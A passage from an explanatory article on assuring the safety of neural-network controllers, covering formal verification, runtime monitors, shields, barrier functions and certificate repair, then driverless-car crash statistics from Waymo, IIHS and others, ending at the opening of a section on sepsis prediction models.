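| Large vertical separation | no strong turn | no answer in time |
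| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | counterexample found |

The counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. The 35 failures were harmless. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so they sometimes recommend a turn even when the other aircraft is far away, which the developers decided was acceptable. The written rule was too strict, and a verification program can't detect that.

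These results were a large advance, since earlier tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. But the proofs were slow. The first property in the table took about 110 hours of computing for the 41 networks. They were also not quite mathematical proofs, because Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time. The group kept the rounding errors small but say this doesn't guarantee a correct result.

### How far the tools have come

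Developers of verification tools now compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the networks used in 2026 ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, were still among the problems nine years after Reluplex.

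The upper figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The 138-million-parameter network is an image classifier, and the competition includes 18 questions about it. The narrowest are whether changing a single pixel can change the answer, which leaves far fewer possibilities to check than letting all 150,528 input values vary. The competition's vision transformers, a design that many large driving models also use, are more informative. Their creators kept them small because transformers are so hard to verify. They have around 70,000 parameters and classify only about 60% of test images correctly. The robot model that Black and colleagues ran in real time has about 40,000 times as many parameters.

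For cameras, it is also hard to specify what to prove. The ACAS Xu inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "directly ahead" as a few inequalities, but nobody can write inequalities that pick out exactly the images that contain a child. Researchers usually prove robustness instead, meaning that small changes to one photograph don't change the network's answer. Such a proof doesn't cover other photographs, and if the original answer was wrong, it shows only that the network gives the same wrong answer for slightly altered versions of that photograph.

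One of the competition's problems, which concerns a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera, avoids this difficulty with a second network. The researchers attached an image generator to the controller. The generator produces a camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings, so a tool has to consider only those four inputs. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera will produce others.

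Rounding also remains a problem. Many tools analyze a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but the computer that runs it rounds numbers, so an input very close to a limit can violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Ladner and colleagues could make their rulings on such inputs reproducible only by always checking them with the same software on the same computer.

Engineers also have to trust the verification program. A team at Stony Brook University built vibecheck, the tool that came second, in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. If a verification tool reports a violation, anyone can check it by running the network on the input the tool found. A report that no violation exists is much harder to check, and a bug in the tool could make that report wrong.

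### From the network to the aircraft

A proof that a network never gives a certain piece of bad advice doesn't show that two aircraft won't collide. The properties above concern one piece of advice at a time. An ACAS Xu network could alternate between "weak left" and "weak right", each defensible when given, while the aircraft flew almost straight ahead. The sensors could also get the distance wrong, so that the network gave the right advice for an aircraft two kilometres away when the real one was much closer.

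To prove something about the flight, engineers have to include its physics. In reachability analysis, they start with a set of possible positions and speeds, then calculate all the commands the network might give for that set and where those commands could take the aircraft. They repeat this for every step and check whether any resulting set includes a collision. Researchers have done this for a learned emergency braking system, among others.

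The sets have complicated shapes, so the program usually replaces each with a slightly larger, simpler one. If this enlarged the set by 5% at every step, it would be more than 11 times too large after 50 steps. The analysis might then report a collision as possible when it could never happen. The proof also needs an assumption about the other aircraft, such as how sharply it can turn. If the assumption allows too many maneuvers, the program can't prove anything safe, but a real pilot may violate one that allows too few.

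### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers don't have to prove anything about the network if a backup can always keep the machine safe. The Simplex architecture uses two controllers. A complex one, which may be a neural network, normally operates the machine. The other is simple enough to verify but usually performs worse. A runtime monitor checks the system's state and switches control to the simple controller before the complex one can put the machine in a state from which the simple one can't recover.

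The timing of the switch is critical. Suppose a car approaches a stationary lorry at 20 m/s and its simple controller does nothing except brake at 7 m/s². The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond. The monitor must switch while the distance $d$ is still greater than

$$v\,(0.1 + 0.3) + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 7} = 8 + 28.6 = 36.6 \text{ metres}$$

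An engineer who forgot the two delays would set the limit at 28.6 metres, and the car could then hit the lorry at more than 10 m/s even though both controllers worked as designed. An overcautious limit is safer, but it makes the car brake for many obstacles that its main controller would have handled smoothly, and the cars behind it have to react.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends Simplex for machines that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as those that process language and images. The learned part may propose any action, but it keeps control only while certain conditions hold. Some conditions, such as a minimum distance, can come from a proof. Others, such as how uncertain the network may be before the monitor steps in, have to come from testing, and the paper stresses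 that such thresholds are not guarantees. A monitor that relies on a detector of unfamiliar inputs inherits that detector's misses and false alarms.

### Shields

A shield leaves the learned controller in charge and blocks only the actions that could lead to a violation. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes the standard way to build one, which treats control as an endless game. On each turn, the controller picks an action, and an opponent called the environment picks that action's worst possible consequence. The shield allows an action only if the controller can still avoid a violation afterwards.

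Imagine a car on a road divided into squares, with a wall at the end. In each turn, it can change its speed by at most one square per turn, and then it moves. The game is lost if it reaches the wall. A program first marks the lost positions, then marks every position and speed from which all available actions lead to a marked one, and continues until nothing changes. The unmarked combinations are safe:

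| Speed (squares per turn) | Smallest safe distance to the wall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 square |
| 2 | 2 squares |
| 3 | 4 squares |
| 4 | 7 squares |

Suppose the car is 7 squares from the wall at speed 3. If it accelerates to 4, it ends up 3 squares away and can no longer stop in time, so the shield blocks this. If it stays at speed 3, it ends up 4 squares away, which is just enough room to stop. At 6 squares, the shield allows only braking. The shield's great advantage over a rough safety margin is that it never intervenes earlier than necessary. But it depends on the program listing every move the environment can make. If the real road is icy and the car can slide an extra square, the whole table is wrong.

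Cano and colleagues extended the method to limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), because a car can avoid the wall and still brake hard enough to injure its passengers. A shield that receives only positions has to calculate these quantities from past positions. The researchers proved that the minimum number of states it must store is one for a limit on speed, two for acceleration and three for jerk. With 100 possible positions, a jerk limit means a million possible histories. The more obvious method stores one more state, which raises the number to 100 million. A real car also has a direction and other vehicles around it, so the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable.

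A shield enforces only the rules its designers specify. A shield that only prevented collisions would have let Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses, because the cars hit nobody.

### Barrier functions and the car ahead

Distances and speeds don't come in squares. A control barrier function avoids the table by measuring safety with a single number $h(x)$, which is positive when the state $x$ is safe and zero at the boundary. The controller may use any action that satisfies

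$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. When $h$ is large, it may fall quickly. As it gets closer to zero, it has to fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the inequality always holds, a system that starts safe therefore stays safe.

For a car that follows another, let $d$ be the gap, $v$ the car's own speed and $v_L$ the speed of the car ahead. A common rule is to stay a fixed time behind, for example 1.5 seconds, which gives $h = d - 1.5\,v$. If $a$ is the car's acceleration, then $h$ changes at the rate $v_L - v - 1.5\,a$, and the inequality becomes

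$$a \le \frac{v_L - v + \alpha h}{1.5}$$

These are the limits if the car drives at 20 m/s, the car ahead drives at 15 m/s and $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second:

| Gap | $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 20 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 40 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 34 m | 4 m | −2 m/s² |
| 30 m | 0 | −3.3 m/s² |

A learned policy can output any value below these limits. If it outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s² at a gap of 40 metres, a filter replaces this with zero, the nearest value allowed. The calculation takes almost no time, which makes the method attractive for systems with tight deadlines.

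But this particular function isn't good enough. If the car ahead drives at only 5 m/s and the gap is 30 metres, the formula demands braking at 10 m/s², and the brakes can manage only 7. The inequality then has no solution that the car can carry out, so the guarantee is empty. A better function takes the brakes into account. If both cars can brake at up to $b$, let

$$h = d - \frac{v^2 - v_L^2}{2b}$$

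This is the gap that would remain if both cars braked as hard as possible until they stopped. When the car behind brakes at $b$, $h$ can't fall, whatever the car ahead does within the same limit, so at least one action is always permitted. In the example, the cars need a gap of 26.8 metres, so 30 metres leaves 3.2 metres to spare.

It doesn't take much to use up 3.2 metres:

- If the sensors overestimate the gap by 4 metres, the car is already in danger, although its own calculation shows a positive $h$.
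- If the road is wet and both cars can brake at only 4 m/s², they need 46.9 metres.
- If the car reacts 0.3 seconds late while the car ahead keeps its speed, it loses 4.5 metres.
- If another vehicle moves into the gap, $d$ drops at once, and the inequality assumed that this couldn't happen.

Engineers can add a margin for each of these errors, but a car with all the margins would leave such a long gap in dense traffic that other drivers would keep moving into it. Engineers therefore have to decide which errors to guard against, and the mathematics doesn't help much with that decision.

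### A correct argument about the wrong world

All these methods start from a description of the world. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a perception system that leaves a pedestrian out of that description. Every later step may be provably correct, but only for a street without that pedestrian.

They propose making the learned part produce an explicit description of objects, their positions and the relations between them, rather than letting it control the machine directly. Each part of the system then gets a contract. For instance, the perception part might have to locate objects to within half a metre in daylight, and engineers would prove that the planner is safe for errors up to that size. During operation, a monitor checks whether the assumptions still hold. If perception can't meet its contract, it should report "unknown" instead of passing on a guess.

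This is a research agenda with few results so far, and the group considers a full proof for a general-purpose model "technically remote". The division of labour seems right where engineers can apply it, but that is much harder with an end-to-end driving model, which produces no list of objects to check. A perception network that misses a pedestrian may also assign high confidence to an empty road, in which case it won't output "unknown".

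### Repairing a proof after the world changes

A proof can also go out of date. For example, a proof that a robot's learned policy avoids every obstacle in a mine may no longer hold after someone leaves a machine in one of the tunnels. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to repair such a proof without starting again.

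The proof takes the form of a barrier certificate, a function $B$ that resembles $h$ with the opposite sign. It has to be zero or negative wherever the system can start and positive in every unsafe state. From every state outside the unsafe region, one step under the policy must satisfy

$$B(x_{\text{next}}) \le \lambda\, B(x)$$

for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If $B$ is zero or negative now, it is therefore zero or negative after the next step, and so on forever, which means that the system never reaches an unsafe state. In this work $B$ is itself a neural network.

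When a new obstacle appears, the method draws a box around it and leaves the policy and the certificate unchanged everywhere else. Inside the box, it first tries to adjust only the last layer of the certificate, which is quick because the conditions are linear in those weights. It can test the conditions only on a finite grid of points, so it adds a margin at each point large enough to ensure that they also hold between points. If no such adjustment works, it changes the policy inside the box as well, and if that fails too, it retrains both there. Finally, it checks that the system can cross the edge of the box in either direction without breaking the guarantee.

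Lv and colleagues tested this on four small control problems, including a pendulum and a car climbing a hill. The method dealt with all five new obstacles in each. The first repair took between 50 seconds and 15 minutes, and later ones took between 11 and 86 seconds because they could build on the earlier repairs. The group reports that repair was 17.3 times faster on average than retraining everything. That average rests on only three cases, with ratios of about 22, 26 and 3.5, because full retraining failed to finish within two hours in all the others. These timeouts are arguably stronger evidence for the method than the average. The repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward than the original policy, which seems an acceptable loss.

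In a comparison over 200 runs with three obstacles, a shield intervened 1,354 times and needed 573 seconds of computing in total, while the repairs took 96 seconds. Repair is clearly better for an obstacle that stays in place, because a shield has to repeat its work every time the robot passes the obstacle.

The method is too slow to help a taxi that comes across an unexpected road closure, because the car has to decide within a second or so. It also assumes that another system has already detected the obstacle and measured its extent, which Waymo's cars may have failed to do at closed lanes. And the grid grows very fast with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points, and one with six needs a trillion.

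### When stopping is the dangerous choice

A Simplex system needs a fallback that is safe wherever the monitor may switch to it. The safety of stopping, the obvious fallback for a driverless car, depends on where the car is and what other cars are doing. A car stopped on a freeway is a hazard. Even pulling over can be dangerous. In 2023, a driverless Cruise car that was pulling over dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it.

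On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off electricity to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars first sent a request to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and cars waited at intersections. Waymo acknowledged that this had added to the congestion. It suspended its service in the city that evening.

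Waiting for a person to confirm is sensible for a single car on an ordinary day, but the power cut triggered this fallback in many cars at once. Suppose staff can answer 50 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If an outage raises this to 60, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour a car has to wait six minutes for an answer. A fallback that works in every test with one car can therefore fail in a fleet. Blocking streets also does the most harm during an emergency, when fire engines and ambulances need them.

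Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days and would adapt them to the size of its fleet. It also planned to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the blockages, but it also removes a human check at junctions where nobody has a green light. Finding out whether the cars are safer with or without that check requires data on accident rates, which a proof about the car's software cannot provide.

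### One failure in a billion hours

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and aviation sets a much stricter standard. For large passenger aircraft, European and American regulators want each type of system failure that could cause a catastrophe to occur no more than about once in $10^9$ flight hours, and they want no single fault to be able to cause one. The number comes from a rough historical calculation. There had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or about one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they divided that rate by 100 to get the limit for each.

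No manufacturer can demonstrate such a low failure rate by flying. To be 95% confident of it, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years.

Whether a backup controller meets the target depends on how independently the network and its monitor fail. If a network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and a monitor independently misses one error in 100,000, the two fail together once in $10^9$ hours, which meets the target. But suppose that one in a hundred of the network's errors comes from a faulty sensor that the monitor also uses, and that the monitor misses all of these. The combined rate is then one in a million hours, a thousand times worse than the target. Giving the monitor separate sensors is therefore at least as valuable as improving the network.

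For conventional software, regulators ask for evidence of careful development rather than a failure rate. Engineers trace each piece of code to a written requirement and test it against that requirement. This approach doesn't work for neural networks. None of the 13,000 or so parameters in an ACAS Xu network implements the rule "turn right if an aircraft approaches from the left", and an inspector couldn't tell from reading them all whether the network follows it.

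Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has been developing a substitute it calls learning assurance. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that the training data cover those conditions, and verify both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft. Its 2024 guidance covered systems that assist people or work alongside them, and left more independent systems and reinforcement learning for later. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal to turn this work into regulation and took comments until February 2026.

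The standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, have been writing a joint standard for the development process, called ARP6983 and ED-324. It was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. Its first edition is meant for models that learn from labelled examples before the flight and don't change afterwards. That includes the ACAS Xu networks, which learned from a table, but not policies learned by trial and error, such as those of the tokamak controller and the racing drone.

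## Measuring the safety of driverless cars

Aircraft makers cannot show that an aircraft meets its safety target by flying it, and car companies face a milder version of this problem. They have to measure a driverless fleet's accident rate by dividing crashes by miles driven, and the worst crashes are so rare that their measured rate is unreliable until the fleet has driven an enormous distance.

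### How many miles a claim needs

Suppose a fleet drives $N$ miles and nobody dies. If its true rate is $\lambda$ deaths per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance of this result is $e^{-\lambda N}$. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would make the result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives satisfies

$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

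After 100 million miles without a death, a fleet's true rate could still be 3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the American average. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than the 2013 average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

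Even a very safe fleet could easily fail this test, because one death is enough to spoil it:

| True death rate of the fleet | Chance of no deaths in 275 million miles |
|---|---|
| same as human drivers | 5% |
| 20% lower | 9% |
| 80% lower | 55% |

If one death occurred, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet whose death rate really is 20% lower than that of human drivers needs 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet with a 20% lower injury rate needs 161 million miles to have the same chance of showing it.

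They concluded that test driving could not settle the question of deaths before the cars went into public use. Companies put driverless taxis into service anyway, and those taxis are now driving the miles needed to answer it. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a preprint on insuring such cars (Jang, 2026). By the end of June 2026 the total was 271.3 million. At that pace, about 17 million miles a month, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

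The software changes many times in 16 months. Jang notes that each release changes the insured risk abruptly, while the risk from human drivers changes gradually. A count over many releases therefore averages in versions no longer on the road. The roads the cars drive on change too, and 100 million miles on city streets in Arizona are weak evidence of safety on freeways or in snow.

### Waymo's count and its human benchmark

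Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside a human benchmark, the rate at which human drivers crash in comparable places. The 271.3 million miles all come from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company gives the differences as numbers and percentages, from which the approximate counts follow:

| Crashes that caused | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
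|---|---|---|---|
| a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% lower |
| an airbag to open in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% lower |
| any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% lower |

Three is a small number, and luck could easily have made it one or six. A 95% Poisson interval accounts for this. Its upper limit is 8.77, the average at which a count of three or fewer would have only a 2.5% chance. Its lower limit is 0.62, the average at which a count of three or more would be equally unlikely. Dividing these limits by 58 gives 15% and 1%, so the reduction is between 85% and 99%, which is too large for luck to explain.

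But the interval accounts only for chance variation in Waymo's count. It is calculated as if the 58 were exact and crashes were independent, which may not be true of cars that share software. Waymo also needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious, and it classes a case as "unknown" until it gets one. Two more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

The 58 comes from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive. Waymo builds its benchmark in four steps:

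1. It keeps only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a comparison.
2. It counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A driverless fleet records its own side of each collision, so the second rate is the fair comparison. For the whole country, the two rates are 1.9 and 3.3 per million miles.
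3. For crashes with any injury, it adds the ones that people don't report. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of them, so 68 reported crashes stand for 100. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates are usually higher in dense districts.

Even without the third step, Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be 74% lower than the benchmark. The fourth step is reasonable in principle, but it depends on a model and can't correct for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

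Waymo combines the data from all its software versions because splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group. A split could work for injury crashes, which average about 11 a month, so a release that doubled the rate would usually stand out after about a month. But serious-injury crashes occur only about once every five months, and a release that doubled their rate could be in use for a year before anyone could tell from the count.

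### A second count by insurance researchers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, made its own count of crashes in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal. The count started with the crash reports that NHTSA requires from every company running automated vehicles. Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact, however slight, whereas people often don't report even substantial damage.

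Researchers merged 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 into 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that occurred off public roads, occurred under human control or involved no real crash, along with two that had no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they judged from the company's description whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

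Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in that period and had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix and San Francisco, while most of the human miles came from Phoenix and Los Angeles. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mix of cities changes the reduction only slightly, to 67%.

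The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on the judgement about which incidents people would report. The 736 incidents include 372 with driverless Waymos. Counting all 372 would put Waymo's rate 83% above the human rate, while counting only the clear "yes" cases would put it 88% below. The group cautiously included the "maybe" cases too. Its method is subjective but has decent support from a check against signs of police involvement in the reports, which appeared in 16% of the "no" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases.

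The cities differed a lot:

| City | Waymo crashes | Million miles | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure is almost meaningless because it is based on only two crashes, which are compatible with any rate from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. The San Francisco figure is more informative but still imprecise: the reduction could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%. In Phoenix, the human rate may be high partly because Arizona requires people to report damage above $300, while the threshold in California and Texas is $1,000.

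The choice of human benchmark matters even more in San Francisco. These are the rates of injury crashes per million miles, with Waymo's own rate and benchmark from its published data and the last human rate from Teoh and colleagues:

| City | Waymo's rate | Waymo's benchmark | IIHS human rate | Waymo lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 71% or 58% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 | 90% or 47% |
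| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 | 65% or 50% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 | 84% or 63% |

For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than five times the IIHS rate. Correcting for unreported injuries raises the IIHS rate only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from geography, since the IIHS rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's benchmark is based on the streets its cars use. Waymo's benchmark comes closer to measuring how people would have done on the same streets, which is the right comparison. But an adjustment this large makes the 90% figure depend heavily on the model behind the adjustment. The IIHS rate understates how often human drivers are in injury crashes, because it leaves out unreported injuries, and Waymo still does much better than that rate in all four cities.

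### Crash types and empty cars

Driverless software can prevent many of the crashes its car would otherwise cause, but it has much less control over an inattentive driver behind it. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle in 2 two-vehicle crashes, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. In 13 others, another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo, a rate 40% below that of human drivers, though this difference could be due to chance. In Waymo's longer record, injury crashes at intersections are 96% rarer than the benchmark, while rear-end injury crashes are only 48% rarer and make up nearly half of the company's total.

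*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a later preprint on automated driving systems (ADS), compares the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. It has a single author and has not been peer reviewed. The method needs no mileage data, so it can include every company that reports to NHTSA. The share of crashes that involved a left turn across oncoming traffic was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share that involved only one vehicle was between a fifth and a little over half as large. The mix of crash types cannot show whether a fleet crashes more or less often, but these results agree with the rate studies.

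A language model sorted the crash descriptions by type, and its labels matched NHTSA's structured data 74% of the time. It also tended to repeat the companies' framing. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang therefore used the structured data to decide who had struck whom.

A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be injured, but 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS count were empty. Among the more serious crashes in Jang's data, someone was injured in 65.6% of those with human drivers and 28.1% of the driverless ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. For driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 43.8%, which narrows the gap to 21.8 points. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

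Jang's 42% applies to how often a crash injures someone, not to Waymo's whole advantage, most of which comes from crashing less. As a rough estimate, driverless cars would have had about 56% more injury crashes if crashes of empty cars had injured people as often as crashes of occupied ones. Adding 56% to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would likely reduce its advantage from 82% to about 72%. If the lower IIHS benchmarks were also used, Waymo's injury rate would still be between 18% and 43% lower than the benchmark in each of the four cities.

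Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car and that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag figure is a strong answer, since crashes that open an airbag are also 82% rarer than the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues add that exposing fewer people to crashes may be a real benefit to the public rather than a statistical illusion, although extra traffic from empty taxis could cancel it.

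### Whose data, and which human driver

Waymo supplies both the crash descriptions and the mileage, so only the judgements in the IIHS count are independent. Small errors in the mileage would hardly matter, because the 82% reduction would disappear only if Waymo had driven less than a fifth of the distance it claims. Missing crashes are a more realistic worry. Companies must report crashes by law, and Waymo argues that it is very unlikely to have missed any with an injury or a deployed airbag. It also publishes the case numbers so that others can check them.

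Insurance claims provide a partly separate check, because the other people in a crash file them. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. Jang reports in the insurance preprint that these rates were 88% and 92% lower than for human drivers in the same areas, and 86% and 90% lower than for drivers of recent car models. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so the study isn't fully independent either. The claims, the police-style count and the airbag data have different weaknesses, but all point to a large reduction.

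These comparisons use the average human driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right standard for deciding whether replacing today's drivers would reduce injuries, but it is a low standard for judging whether a car drove well. Teoh and colleagues note that beating the average doesn't make a fleet "safe". A sober, attentive driver would set a higher standard, but nobody records how many miles such people drive, so researchers can't calculate their crash rate directly. Waymo instead uses a simulated attentive driver to study particular conflicts, as it did after the collision in Santa Monica.

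### Deaths, and dangerous driving without a crash

The IIHS data contain no fatal crash involving a driverless Waymo, but this is weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and would have none a third of the time.

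Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number is about six. A record with none or one would then be good evidence of a lower rate, but three would not be. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result in the areas where it drives. The right expected number may well be below six, because the IIHS rate includes faster roads than the ones Waymo mostly uses. Even so, a useful comparison of deaths on city streets should be possible within a few years if the fleet keeps growing.

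Until then, Waymo relies partly on simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are plausible, because software does not drive drunk or speed. But human drivers caused these crashes, so the simulations can't reveal the kinds of crash that only software would cause.

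A crash rate also leaves out dangerous driving that hurts nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed lane where people are working. Waymo argues that its low crash rates show its cars can handle the many difficult situations human drivers face. This argument is convincing for common hazards, such as a driver running a red light, but not for rare ones.

Counting a fleet's dangerous mistakes can reveal a danger long before counting deaths does. Suppose a fleet makes a particular mistake once every million miles, and the mistake kills someone one time in 100. That mistake alone would cause one death per 100 million miles, about as many as human drivers cause in all crashes combined. In its first 50 million miles, the fleet would make the mistake about 50 times, with a 61% chance that nobody had died.

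The number of times driverless cars illegally pass school buses is hard to interpret without knowing how often they encounter stopped buses. Twenty violations would be alarming in 200 encounters and much less so in 200,000. Cities and regulators learn about violations from bus cameras, police and news reports, which don't record how often the cars stopped correctly. Waymo could count the encounters using its sensor data, and publishing the total would make these incidents far easier to judge. Comparing the cars with human drivers would require the same figures for humans, which a school district could collect with cameras on its buses.

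### Other companies

Public data are not enough to calculate crash rates for American operators other than Waymo. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that a list of incidents helps regulators notice problems, but comparing safety also requires a measure of the driving in which incidents could have occurred.

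The crash rate of driverless cars from Cruise, which General Motors owned, cannot be calculated without the missing mileage data. The IIHS group found 41 police-reportable crashes with these cars, nearly all of them in 2023. Their rate would have been about half the human average in the study if they had driven 20 million miles, but twice that average if they had driven 5 million.

For Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, the group counted ten police-reportable crashes up to the end of 2024 and classed none of them as driverless. Tesla began its taxi service in 2025, after the study period. No one can calculate a crash rate for either company from the crashes it has to report without knowing its driverless mileage. Data on ordinary Teslas with a driver supervising the software can't show how often the driverless taxis crash, because the driver prevents some of the crashes the software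 would have caused.

Baidu has reported that its cars have driven about 150 million miles without a safety driver. By the 3/N rule, a record with no deaths over that distance would put the upper limit on the death rate at about 2 per 100 million miles. But NHTSA's reporting rule doesn't apply in China, and a fair comparison with human drivers would need a complete count of Apollo Go's crashes and a human benchmark for the same Chinese streets. Waymo's results can't replace either, because they come from different software on different roads.

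Independent testing could provide some evidence about companies that publish little, and could do so before their cars carry passengers. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests of Autoware.Universe, a version of the open-source driving program Autoware, in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. The program showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver.

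This result doesn't carry over to commercial taxis, and a crash rate from such tests is only as realistic as the traffic in them. But the tests revealed previously unknown failures in dangerous situations, and they didn't depend on the developer's own account of its crashes.

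## Medical models that warn clinicians or set a dose

Hundreds of American hospitals installed a sepsis alarm made by Epic, a supplier of patient-record software, before researchers outside the company had tested it properly. Unlike a driverless car, a sepsis alarm can't act on its prediction, so it helps the patient only if a nurse reads the warning and a doctor starts treatment sooner than they would have anyway. Treatment has no fixed deadline, but each hour of delay is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026).

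### From the patient's record to an antibiotic

In December 2022, two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego began using COMPOSER, a deep neural network. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, describe how a warning reaches the patient's bedside:

1. Once an hour, software collects the patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, existing illnesses and medicines from the electronic record.
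2. The system checks whether the patient resembles those in its training data. If not, it marks the case "indeterminate" and gives no warning.
3. Otherwise, the network calculates a risk score for sepsis starting within the next four hours.
4. If the score is above a threshold, an alert with the main reasons appears when a nurse next opens the patient's chart.
5. The nurse answers that there is no suspected infection, that treatment is already under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately.
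6. The doctor decides whether to order tests, antibiotics and fluids.

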